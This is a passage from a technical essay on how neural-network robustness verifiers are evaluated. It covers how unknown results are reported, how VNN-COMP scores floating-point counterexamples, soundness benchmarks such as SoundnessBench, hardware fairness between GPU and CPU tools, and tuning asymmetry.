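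*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a misalignment between training and verification, in which bounds of one kind tend to be loose on networks that were not trained against them. Using one verifier for every network is fairer than quoting old figures, but the number of unknown results can still differ between networks. In the tables by Mao and colleagues, who used MN-BaB for every network, the three best certified accuracies at 2/255 are 64.41%, 64.21% and 63.61%. The ranges starting at these values extend to 67.69%, 66.09% and 65.56% respectively, so all three overlap.

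The time limit seems to matter less than the verifier, at least for networks produced by certified training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared training methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of networks that no other network beats on both ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutting α,β-CROWN's limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the final fronts unchanged and reduced the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227. TinyImageNet needed a longer limit of 250 seconds.

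This is good evidence that researchers can compare such networks by certified accuracy without very long runs. It doesn't show how robust the networks truly are, because an image that takes α,β-CROWN more than 1,000 seconds counts as a failure under both limits.

### Four ways to report unknowns

Authors can count unknowns as failures, report a range, list unknowns in a separate column, or leave out every instance that some tool did not solve. An invented example shows how these choices affect results for different kinds of tools. Three tools run on two networks, with 50 correctly classified images for each network. Tool A is complete. Tool B is incomplete and stops after computing bounds once. Tool C is complete but crashes on the second network because it does not support one of the layers.

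| Tool | Proven | Refuted | Timed out | Gave up | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 36 | 25 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| C | 33 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 50 |

Tools A, B and C score 60%, 36% and 33% respectively. B and C look about equally weak, although C may be the best tool on the one network it can load.

A's results put the true robust accuracy between 60% and 75%, B's between 36% and 75%, and C's between 33% and 87%. All three ranges are correct, and they describe the networks rather than the tools. A wide range means only that the tool left many images undecided. If the tools are sound, researchers can combine their verdicts. Suppose A proved 30 of the images on the first network and refuted 12. Using C's verdicts on the first network and A's on the second gives a range of 63% to 74%, which is narrower than the range from any single tool.

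A separate column is the only one of the four options from which readers can learn what to do about the unknowns. More time might help A, but not B, which had already stopped. C needs a programmer to add the missing layer. The column should distinguish timeouts, deliberate stops and crashes, because a single total would hide these differences.

If a comparison leaves out every instance that any tool failed to solve, and B solved 30 of the 100 images on the first network, at most 30 images remain. Every tool solved all of the remaining images, so they can't be used to compare how much the tools can prove. Adding one weak tool also shrinks the set of images on which all the tools are compared.

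A milder rule leaves out only the networks that a tool does not support. On the first network alone, C solves 46 images, A 42 and B 30. This is the right comparison for users whose networks all resemble the first one, but if rankings were based on it, a developer could improve a tool's rank by not supporting hard networks.

VNN-COMP gives no points for an unknown result. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, answers "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs, the limit of its sampling method. Bright, another entrant that year, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and it entered 11 of the 24 main benchmarks. It solved 2,048 instances, which is 61% of the whole track but 85% of the 2,408 instances in the benchmarks it entered. A user who needs one tool for everything should look at the 61%. The 85% is a better measure of Bright's algorithm, but it is not comparable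 with α,β-CROWN's 94% on the whole track. A fair comparison would need α,β-CROWN's count on the same 11 benchmarks.

Even a label such as "unsupported" may not explain why a verifier reached no verdict. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, which on average gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and incorrect ones on 3%, leaving about 86% undecided. Supplying code for mathematical functions that the tools did not fully support, such as tanh, improved the results very little, so missing functions were not the main reason for the unknowns.

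### When an unknown should count as a failure

Suppose an aircraft maker may use a classifier only on images for which it has a proof of robustness. An image that is probably robust but unproven is then no more useful to the maker than one with a counterexample. Certified accuracy is the right measure for this maker, provided that it is computed with the verifier and time limit the maker will use.

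Counting unknowns as failures also works for comparing verifiers on the same networks and images, because the true robust accuracy is then the same for every tool. But certified accuracy doesn't measure how well a verifier finds counterexamples, so a comparison of complete verifiers should also report the share of images for which each tool found one.

The convention misleads when authors use it to rank networks or training methods by robustness. A defender could reply that certified training is supposed to produce networks that are easy to verify, so a network that a leading verifier can't resolve in 1,000 seconds has not met that goal. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos similarly urge the field to aim for verification that takes little compute instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

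That is a reasonable case for ranking networks by certified accuracy, but the ranking may differ from one based on robustness. On Kaulen's figures, CNN-7 is the better network at 2/255 for anyone who needs proofs from α,β-CROWN within 1,000 seconds. Whether it is more robust depends on 2,091 images that α,β-CROWN could not decide.

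## Wrong answers and the checking of counterexamples

Certified accuracy and counts of solved instances are reliable only if the verifier's verdicts are correct. Researchers can detect a wrong "violated" verdict by running the network on the claimed counterexample, but they can detect a wrong "holds" verdict only by finding a counterexample that the verifier missed, and they may never find one.

### Wrong answers that nobody detects

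The two-pixel network from the first section shows how easily a search can miss a counterexample. At a radius of 0.151, the network is not robust, because the pixels can differ by up to 0.302 and any difference above 0.3 changes the prediction. But such differences occur only in two corners of the region, which together make up about 1/23,000 of its area. A program that tried 1,000 random images would find no counterexample about 96% of the time. If it answered "holds", another tool that searched in the same way would probably not expose the mistake.

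SobolBox improves on this kind of sampling by spreading its points evenly over the region and refining the most promising ones with an optimiser. On the two-pixel network, the optimiser would soon reach one of the corners, but on a large network it can get stuck at a local optimum. Its author calls the resulting "holds" answers unsound, but SobolBox received credit for 1,122 of them under the stricter of the two checks in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. Only α,β-CROWN (1,493) and NeuralSAT (1,382) had more. PyRAT, which computes guaranteed bounds, had 1,074.

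Many of SobolBox's answers may be right, since a property is often true when a thorough search finds no counterexample. But only a valid counterexample from another tool can refute a "holds" answer, so some of the 1,122 may be wrong because every tool missed the violation.

Verifiers designed to be sound can also give wrong answers that no other verifier exposes. *SoundnessBench* reports that in 2023 Marabou answered "holds" on every instance of the ViT benchmark, whose proposers had removed the images they could attack. No other entrant could refute any of these answers, which were later found to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

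### Why a counterexample can fail on another machine

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Networks mostly add less extreme numbers, so a change of order usually affects only the last digits. CPUs, GPUs and software libraries may each use a different order, and Manino and colleagues point out that the ONNX file format does not necessarily specify one.

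When a counterexample barely violates the property, tiny numerical differences can change the result of the check. Suppose the margin is −0.0000003 on the GPU where the verifier found the counterexample and +0.0000002 on the CPU where the organisers check it. The network misclassifies the image on the GPU but not on the CPU. An attack that stops at the first violation it finds can return such a borderline point even if there are much clearer violations nearby.

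Rounding can also break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|) and never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would correctly prove this property, but the program that runs would still violate it.

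The same researchers also translated six small networks from the 2022 competition into C and reran the counterexamples that the competing tools had found. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples still worked in C. This rate is low, but it could be higher for larger networks, which involve more operations and so more rounding.

### Two rankings for the 2025 competition

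While preparing their report, the 2025 organisers noticed that some counterexamples were valid on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the report would therefore give two sets of results. The first counts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly in the organisers' own run. The second also counts counterexamples that fall short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁶.

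| Tool | Score, exact | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Wrong answers, exact | Wrong answers, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place, and every other tool keeps its rank.

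A more lenient check produces more wrong answers because it accepts more counterexamples to "holds" answers. Suppose SobolBox returns "holds" on an instance, and α,β-CROWN returns a counterexample that misses by 0.0000002 on the organisers' machine. Under the exact check, the counterexample is rejected and SobolBox earns ten points. If the tolerance is applied, the counterexample is accepted, so SobolBox's answer is counted as wrong and it loses 150 points.

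The published counts fit this explanation. For every tool, credited "holds" answers fall by exactly as much as wrong answers rise. SobolBox's credited "holds" answers, for example, fall from 1,122 to 740, and NNV's from 747 to 728. Each tool has the same number of credited counterexamples in both sets. The exact check therefore seems to have taken no credit from the tools whose counterexamples failed it, and only to have kept other tools' "holds" answers from being counted as wrong.

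Wu told the participants that the tolerance changed the ranking only in fifth and sixth place, but it affected the scores more. α,β-CROWN gained 33.1 points although none of its own counts changed, because each benchmark score is relative to the best tool's. Its 1,600 points are the maximum for 16 benchmarks, so with the tolerance no other tool beat it on any of them. Its lead over NeuralSAT grew from 136.7 points to 239.9. NNV lost 99.1 points through 19 new errors, while SobolBox lost only 64.3 through 382, probably because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so once a tool's score reaches zero, more errors on that benchmark do not lower it further.

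Neither set of results is clearly correct. The exact check can let a wrong "holds" stand because of a rounding error, while the tolerance can penalise a correct proof if the property is true by less than a millionth. Most of SobolBox's new errors are probably real, since its answers rest on sampling. NNV's are harder to judge because its team added a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the totals don't show whether the 19 errors came from that method or from its sound ones. PyRAT's team claims floating-point soundness, so its two errors could be properties that were true by a tiny margin.

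### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers replaced the tolerance with a stricter procedure. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem itself, because an instance can hold as written and be violated once the constraints are relaxed. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both count as correct. The new check works as follows:

1. The submitted input must lie exactly within the allowed region.
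2. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks, on a CPU.
3. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that answered "holds".
4. If the outputs miss by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool avoids a penalty, but its counterexample cannot refute anyone else's "holds".

The report is inconsistent about how many points a near miss gets. According to one sentence, only exact counterexamples get the regular score, but according to another, near misses get full points. If they did get full points, two verifiers could still both score points for opposite answers on the same instance, which was the organisers' objection to the old tolerance.

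The organisers call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that the reference run is also subject to rounding, so the classification of a borderline counterexample can depend on how the run is executed. The reference hardware can also vary, because the check runs on the CPU of whichever machine type the team chose.

The rule also leaves a false "holds" unpenalized if every counterexample that rival verifiers submit is a near miss. It would probably have removed SobolBox's 382 additional errors from the 2025 results. Verifiers could prevent many such disputes by continuing their attack after the first violation until the margin is clearly below zero. Kaulen and colleagues similarly suggest research into counterexamples that work across different hardware.

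Eight of the 13 tools had wrong answers in 2026:

| Tool | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts are a poor measure of soundness because they combine refuted "holds" answers with "violated" answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, which is consistent with the output bug its developer reported. A tool's count also depends on the competing tools and the benchmarks. NeuralSAT's version was the same in both years, yet its count rose from at most 17 to 94. nnenum's count rose from 0 to 58. Its team had changed how it handles convolutions and added some support for residual connections, which may have introduced a bug, but new instances or stronger competing tools could also have exposed an old one.

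### SoundnessBench

If the correct answer is known in advance, evaluators can detect a wrong "holds" even when no other verifier can refute it. *SoundnessBench* uses networks trained to contain known counterexamples that attacks rarely find. It has 206 of these counterexamples across 26 small networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

For each network, the researchers generated 20 random inputs and, for ten of them, chose a point near the edge of the allowed region around the input. They then trained the network to misclassify those ten points but correctly classify every other point that a PGD attack could find. These aims conflict, so the training needed two adjustments. The training objective stops rewarding misclassification once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier to find. The part of the objective that rewards correct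 classification uses the attack's results from the last 300 rounds of training, because training on only the newest results tends to undo earlier fixes.

After training, the researchers discarded every planted counterexample for which PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, or AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, found a violation in the same region. The remaining counterexamples lie very close to correctly classified points, at an average distance of 0.00026 on one network with a radius of 0.5. The ten inputs without planted counterexamples are there so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

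The researchers tested four verifiers with 100 seconds per instance, and three gave wrong answers. When splitting on internal units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported the same ten false properties as proved, all on networks with average-pooling layers. When splitting on inputs, α,β-CROWN reported seven false properties as proved and NeuralSAT reported four. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 as proved, on vision transformers and on a network with tanh units. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, though neither supports the vision transformers.

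α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it silently returned wrong bounds for networks where this was not so. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its authors suspect the connection to a commercial optimiser, Gurobi.

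The shared bug is a strong argument against relying on agreement between tools. In a competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have appeared to confirm each other's results on ten false properties. SuperSimple, the baseline tool from 2026, uses the same library, so its agreement would have provided little further evidence.

A tool can be unsound even if it gives no wrong answers on the benchmark. A tool that always answers "unknown" would never be wrong, and a tool that can prove few instances has few chances to be wrong. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the instances without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 45% when it split on internal units. The benchmark also cannot reveal bugs in layer types that its networks don't contain.

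The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which, according to its proposers, every property is false. The organisers do not seem to have used this information in scoring, because both their 2025 and 2026 reports list the use of known answers as an idea for the future. If so, a wrong "holds" on this benchmark would still have earned points unless a rival found the hidden counterexample. If the proposers' description is accurate, the five apparent proofs from this benchmark mentioned in the section on time limits were all wrong.

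### SAT ReLU and NeuroCodeBench 2.0

SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. The benchmark's author, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones.

The network takes a number between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For each clause, a ReLU outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's main output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so when every input is 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

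With the main output alone, fractional inputs could give a counterexample even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". But with a = b = 0.5, the ReLU for each clause computes max(0, 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the main output is 1. The network therefore has another output, the sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all variables, which is zero only if every x is 0 or 1. At a = b = 0.5, this output is 1. A counterexample must have a main output of at least 1 and a sum of at most 0, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

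The design also shows how an exact check can reject a counterexample that is correct except for a small numerical error. If a tool returns 0.9999999 for a variable that should be 1, the check output is 0.0000001 instead of 0. A small tolerance would accept the answer without making any unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the set of 912 C programs on which Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, includes 96 networks built in a similar way. Across the whole set, 450 properties are true and 462 are false. For the mathematical functions, the researchers established the answers by trying every possible 32-bit input. On average, the verifiers returned 11% correct and 3% wrong verdicts, so about one verdict in five was wrong. That is a poor record for programs meant to provide guarantees, but the test did not include specialised tools such as α,β-CROWN, so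 it doesn't measure their reliability.

Even this benchmark depends partly on other verifiers. 125 of its true properties come from two VNN-COMP benchmarks, and Manino and colleagues write that they had to trust the competition tools' verdicts on those.

### Proofs that another program can check

Tests with known answers can reveal bugs, but they don't show whether a particular "holds" on an ordinary network is correct. A proof-producing verifier writes out its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the proof could list the cases p ≥ q and q ≥ p and give the inequalities that show the margin is at least 0.1 in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that the inequalities follow. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases, so bugs in most of the verifier's code can't lead to a wrong "holds"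 that passes it.

Proof size and checking time grow with the number of cases. Suppose branch and bound ends with 100,000 cases on a network with 10,000 ReLUs, and the proof stores one four-byte number per ReLU for each case. The proof of a single property then takes up 4 GB, and the checker has to go through all of it. A bound that a GPU computed in 32-bit arithmetic may also fall just short when the checker recomputes it exactly, so the verifier needs some slack or slower, sound arithmetic. Checking a proof over the real numbers does not establish that the property survives rounding when the network runs.

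Developers also have to implement proof output for each technique their verifier uses. *SoundnessBench* objects that proof production is specific to one verifier and cannot be used to test most others. In both 2025 and 2026, the competition organisers described requiring proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal. In the 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on generating such proofs, one of them by NeuralSAT's developers.

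A competition could start by asking for proofs of a random sample of "holds" answers. If 1% of a tool's "holds" answers were wrong, checking 300 randomly chosen ones would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. Until tools can produce such proofs, developers can catch some bugs with a simpler test. ACT, a 2026 entrant, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds proves that they are wrong, but the test can miss wrong bounds.

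## Differences in hardware

The choice of machine affects borderline counterexamples, and almost any machine also suits some verifiers better than others, because some run mostly on a graphics card (GPU) and others on an ordinary processor (CPU).

### Why bound propagation suits a GPU

A CPU has a small number of fast cores that can each do something different. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, so it is fast when a job consists of many similar calculations that don't depend on each other.

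Linear bound propagation consists largely of calculations that a GPU can do in parallel. To bound the units in one layer, a verifier writes each unit as a linear formula over the layer before, rewrites that formula in terms of the layer before that, and continues back to the input pixels. Müller and colleagues show that, apart from the ReLUs, each step is a matrix multiplication. With 1,000 units per layer, a step takes a billion multiplications, but none of the million numbers in the result depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them together. In branch and bound, a GPU can also bound many cases at once. Xu and colleagues' verifier splits 200 or 400 cases at a time.

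Other verifiers bound each case by solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) or a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must also be whole numbers. The classic method for linear programs improves a candidate solution in steps, each of which depends on the last, so most of a GPU's many units would be idle. Most of these verifiers therefore use a solver such as Gurobi on the CPU. They can solve different cases on different cores, but a machine has only dozens of cores, compared with the thousands of units on a GPU.

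The choice of machine also favors some algorithms over others. On one set of hard problems, BaBSR, a verifier based on linear programming, explored an average of 1,843 branches in 2,875 seconds. Xu and colleagues' verifier explored 96,755 in 634 seconds, about 240 times as many per second. A linear program usually gives a tighter bound on each branch than a single round of bound propagation, so a verifier that uses linear programming can succeed with fewer branches.

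### Four ideas of a fair machine

Evaluators could give each tool the same machine, a machine with the same hourly price, the same amount of energy, or the machine that suits it best. In a hypothetical comparison on one set of problems, tool G propagates bounds on a GPU and tool C solves integer programs on a CPU.

| Machine | Price per hour | Power | Time for G | Time for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
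| 64 CPU cores, no GPU | $3 | 0.4 kW | 20 h | 4 h |
| 8 CPU cores, one GPU | $3 | 0.6 kW | 3 h | 25 h |
| 64 CPU cores, four GPUs | $15 | 2 kW | 1 h | 4 h |

When both tools run on the same machine, C is five times as fast as G if the machine has no GPU, and G is about eight times as fast as C if it has 8 cores and a GPU. The result therefore depends mostly on which machine the evaluators pick. Using the same machine is a good choice for comparing two tools of the same type, or for a reader who owns that machine.

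With an equal hourly price of $3, each tool runs on the cheaper machine that suits it, and G finishes in three hours while C takes four. This is the most useful comparison for people who rent computers. But rental prices also reflect supply and demand. If the machine with one GPU rose to $5 an hour, the whole job would cost $15 with G and $12 with C, although neither tool had changed.

On the same two machines, C uses less energy than G (1.6 kWh versus 1.8 kWh). That matters to someone with a limited power supply or a large electricity bill. Energy is hard to measure on a rented machine, which is often part of a larger server, and VNN-COMP's rules limit time, not energy.

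If each tool gets its best machine regardless of price, G needs one hour and C needs four. This comparison shows how fast each method can go, but it favours developers with expensive equipment. It also sets no clear limit on hardware, since G might run even faster on eight GPUs.

### The machines in VNN-COMP

The competition follows the equal-price approach. In 2021 teams had two options at Amazon's cloud service: one with 48 virtual CPUs and no GPU, and p3.2xlarge, which has a V100 GPU but only 8 virtual CPUs. (A virtual CPU is usually half of a physical core.)

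That choice was awkward for tools that need both a GPU and a CPU. The ERAN team wrote that its tool needs both to be relatively strong, because otherwise one holds up the other, as had happened on the GPU machine. The α,β-CROWN team also called that machine's CPUs weak and expected its integer-programming step to help more on a GPU machine with strong CPUs. Bak and colleagues noted that several teams had said the same and suggested offering more types of machine.

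In 2022 the organisers added g5.8xlarge, which has a GPU and four times as many virtual CPUs as p3.2xlarge. The table shows the three instance types available in 2025 and 2026 and which tools used them, according to Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al.

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU | Tools in 2025 | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | nnenum, PyRAT, SobolBox | nnenum, SobolBox, SuperSimple |
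| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | α,β-CROWN, CORA, NeuralSAT, NNV | α,β-CROWN, ACT, Agate, Bright, CORA, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Vibecheck |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | none | none |

Brix and colleagues give the 2022 price of all three types as around three dollars an hour. Prices of $2.60 and $3.20 would both fit that description, though the second is 23% higher. The hardware rules for 2025 and 2026 describe the machines as equal-cost but list no prices. At three dollars an hour, a tool that used the full six hours on each of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026 would cost the organisers $432. The organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers, and they say this also makes it easier to leave Amazon's cloud. If they leave, they will need another way to decide which machines are equivalent.

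The eight highest-ranked tools in 2026 all ran on g5.8xlarge, and the three on m5.16xlarge, which has no GPU, finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. This is weak evidence that a GPU is the better choice, because the tools also differ in their methods. For example, SuperSimple never splits a problem, and SobolBox relies on sampling. In 2025 PyRAT came third on the machine without a GPU, ahead of CORA and NNV on machines with one. NNV's team explained that only one of its methods used the GPU that year, so the others ran on half as many virtual CPUs as m5.16xlarge has.

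How much a GPU helps also depends on the type of problem. Bak and colleagues observe that GPU tools generally did better in 2021, but VeriNet came second overall without a GPU. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have only 300 units each, VeriNet and nnenum scored higher on CPUs than any GPU tool. Both solved 185 instances, as did α,β-CROWN and OVAL on GPUs, but they earned more points for speed, even after the organisers corrected for the GPU tools' longer start-up.

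### Separating the algorithm from the device

Setups in papers vary more than those in the competition. *PEREGRiNN* ran the tools on single-core virtual machines with 30 GB of memory each, at most four at a time, on a host with 48 hardware threads. Limiting every tool to one core comes close to comparing the total work that each algorithm needs, which is a reasonable aim. But it removes any benefit from parallel search, which Marabou and nnenum support. The paper reports that PEREGRiNN was 1.25 times as fast as nnenum on average, a lead that PEREGRiNN might lose on a machine with even a few cores.

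Xu and colleagues state that all methods in their comparison used "1 CPU with 1 GPU". According to their appendix, every method had one CPU core, but BaBSR and another solver-based tool, MIPplanet, did not use the GPU, and two others used it only to choose which ReLU to split. Xu and colleagues justify the single core by saying that BaBSR and MIPplanet can use only one effectively. That may be true of the published programs, but the approach itself isn't limited to one core. Xu and colleagues' own verifier sometimes falls back on linear programs, and they note that it could solve these in parallel with several CPUs. A version of BaBSR that solved its linear programs in parallel on 64 cores would be a stronger baseline.

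The paper also contains some of the best evidence for separating the two sources of speed. Its verifier improves on BaBSR by adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds until they are tight and by processing cases in batches. Xu and colleagues measured average times with and without the batches:

| Problem set | BaBSR | Tighter bounds, one split at a time | Tighter bounds, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
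| Base network, easy | 522 s | 94 s | 12 s |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 s | 362 s | 42 s |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s | 1,384 s | 634 s |
| Wide network | 3,326 s | 737 s | 375 s |
| Deep network | 2,855 s | 287 s | 82 s |

The tighter bounds sped up verification by a factor of 2 to 10, and batching, which uses the GPU's parallel units, by a further factor of 2 to 9. Batching without the tighter bounds was slightly slower than BaBSR on all five sets, so the GPU gave no advantage until the bounds were tight enough. These results don't fully separate the effect of the bounds from that of the GPU, because the version without batching also ran on the GPU.

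A second appendix gives results without a GPU. On a single CPU core, the new verifier was still much faster than BaBSR, so part of its advantage must come from the algorithm or its implementation. Adding cores made it faster, though less than proportionally, and with eight cores it was still much slower than with one core and a GPU. This gap was largest on the wide and deep networks. The GPU therefore also contributes substantially to the verifier's speed, at least on that hardware.

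The GPUPoly results are harder to separate. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on a V100 and DeepPoly, its CPU version, on a 14-core server processor that was faster than the one in the GPU machine. Both tools compute equally precise bounds, so the difference lies only in speed. These are the median times per image:

| Network | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×500 | normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
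| MNIST, ConvSuper | normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10, 6×500 | normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | robust | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,300 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | robust | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,100 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | robust | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,100 |

(The paper's text gives a speedup of at most 250 for normally trained networks, which doesn't match these times.)

GPUPoly's speedups over DeepPoly are roughly 20 to 40 times as high for the robustly trained networks. Most of the extra gain probably comes from a change to the algorithm. Once GPUPoly's bounds establish that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, it stops refining them, because its approximation of the ReLU is then exact. In robustly trained networks, this usually happens early. DeepPoly always completes the calculation, but a CPU program could stop early too.

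The remaining factor of about 1,000 is still too large to come from the hardware alone. Müller and colleagues say that a modern CPU offers at least ten times less parallelism than a GPU, and the V100's peak arithmetic speed is only a little more than ten times that of a 14-core server processor of its generation. Much of the rest is probably due to better code. For convolutional layers, for example, DeepPoly stores its formulas in a format that prevents the CPU from processing several numbers with one instruction, while GPUPoly stores its formulas in small dense blocks. An equally careful CPU program might close much of the gap, but Müller and colleagues don't test one.

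### Precision as a hidden hardware choice

The precision of a verifier's arithmetic affects its speed, much as the hardware does. A verifier can use 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic to reduce rounding errors, and it can also keep its bounds valid despite the errors that remain. To keep its bounds valid, GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. According to Müller and colleagues, this doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations. It also prevents GPUPoly from using the highly optimised standard libraries for matrix multiplication.

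The slowdown can be much greater in other designs. In 2021 the ERAN team reported that its rounding-safe arithmetic took four times as many operations, and that 64-bit work was up to 16 times slower than 32-bit work on some GPUs. Together these make rounding-safe 64-bit arithmetic up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the figure that Bak and colleagues give. In the worst case, a five-minute limit would give ERAN the equivalent of less than five seconds of ordinary 32-bit work.

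Of the 12 tools that year, only ERAN was listed as using rounding-safe arithmetic throughout, apart from its external solver. On the residual networks, it proved 43 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 58. Slower arithmetic may explain part of the difference, but the two tools also use different algorithms, so the scores don't isolate its effect. Running α,β-CROWN in both 32-bit and 64-bit mode would at least show how much the extra precision reduces that tool's performance.

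How much 64-bit arithmetic slows a tool down also depends on the GPU. Nvidia designed the V100 for scientific computing and gave it many 64-bit units, while the A10G's chip is mainly for graphics and has few. A team whose tool needs 64-bit arithmetic on the GPU might therefore do better on p3.2xlarge than on g5.8xlarge, if 8 virtual CPUs and less memory are enough.

GPU memory matters for a similar reason. Müller and colleagues could not compare GPUPoly with a full GPU version of CROWN because that version ran out of memory on a 16 GB card for most of their networks. Xu and colleagues chose one limit on the number of open cases in their search to suit their GPU's memory. A card with more memory could change both results.

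Some tools use slower arithmetic to guard against rounding errors, and whether a comparison should penalise them for this depends on the user. Users who need proofs that hold despite rounding errors should compare only tools that provide them. For everyone else, comparing tools in their fastest mode is fair, provided that the table lists the precision alongside the machine.

### Progress from year to year

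Hardware also complicates claims about progress. Bak and colleagues reported that tools had become significantly faster and more scalable since 2020 on two benchmarks used in both competitions. But the teams had used their own computers in 2020, and the report acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the speedup came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

To separate the two, researchers need to run the old tool on the new machine and the new tool on the old machine. These invented times show why:

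| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 s | 50 s |
| New tool | 80 s | 10 s |

A report that compares only last year's run with this year's shows a tenfold gain, from 100 seconds to 10. The old tool runs twice as fast on the new machine as on the old one, but the new tool runs eight times as fast, perhaps because its developers wrote it for a GPU that the old machine lacked. The new tool is 1.25 times as fast as the old one on the old machine and five times as fast on the new one. All four ratios are correct, so the hardware's share of the tenfold gain has no single value.

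The same three machine types were available in 2022, 2025 and 2026, which makes results from those years easier to compare, but teams can still switch between them. PyRAT, which finished third in both 2025 and 2026, moved from the machine without a GPU in 2025 to g5.8xlarge in 2026. Any change in the number of instances it solves on an unchanged benchmark could come from the new machine, changes to the program or both. Running the 2025 version on the new machine would show how much the move alone contributed, if that version can use the GPU.

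## How the compared tools are configured and tuned

Even on the same machine, a verifier's results depend on its settings, which determine, for example, how long it runs attacks before trying a proof, how many cases it bounds at once and when it calls an integer-programming solver. König notes that most verifiers have dozens of settings or rely on solvers that have many of their own. Authors know which of their own tool's settings matter and have good reason to adjust them until the tool does well, but they usually know less about a rival's settings and have less reason to adjust them. This leads to tuning asymmetry, in which one tool at its best is compared with others on default or reduced settings.

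In this invented example, two tools run on the same 100 instances:

| Tool | Solved with default settings | Solved with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 |
| B | 65 | 72 |

Verifier A might solve 10 more instances than verifier B when A's authors tune A and leave B at its defaults, while B might lead by 12 when B's authors tune only B. With both at their defaults, B might lead by 5, and with both tuned, A might lead by 3. Readers can't tell which of these four comparisons a paper reports unless the authors describe how they configured each tool.

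### How rivals end up at a disadvantage

*PEREGRiNN* compares its tool with four others. Venus ran with five settings that the paper lists but doesn't explain. Marabou and Neurify ran with their defaults, except for a limit of one thread, and nnenum ran without its search for counterexamples. The thread limit probably made little difference by itself, because each tool had only one core anyway.

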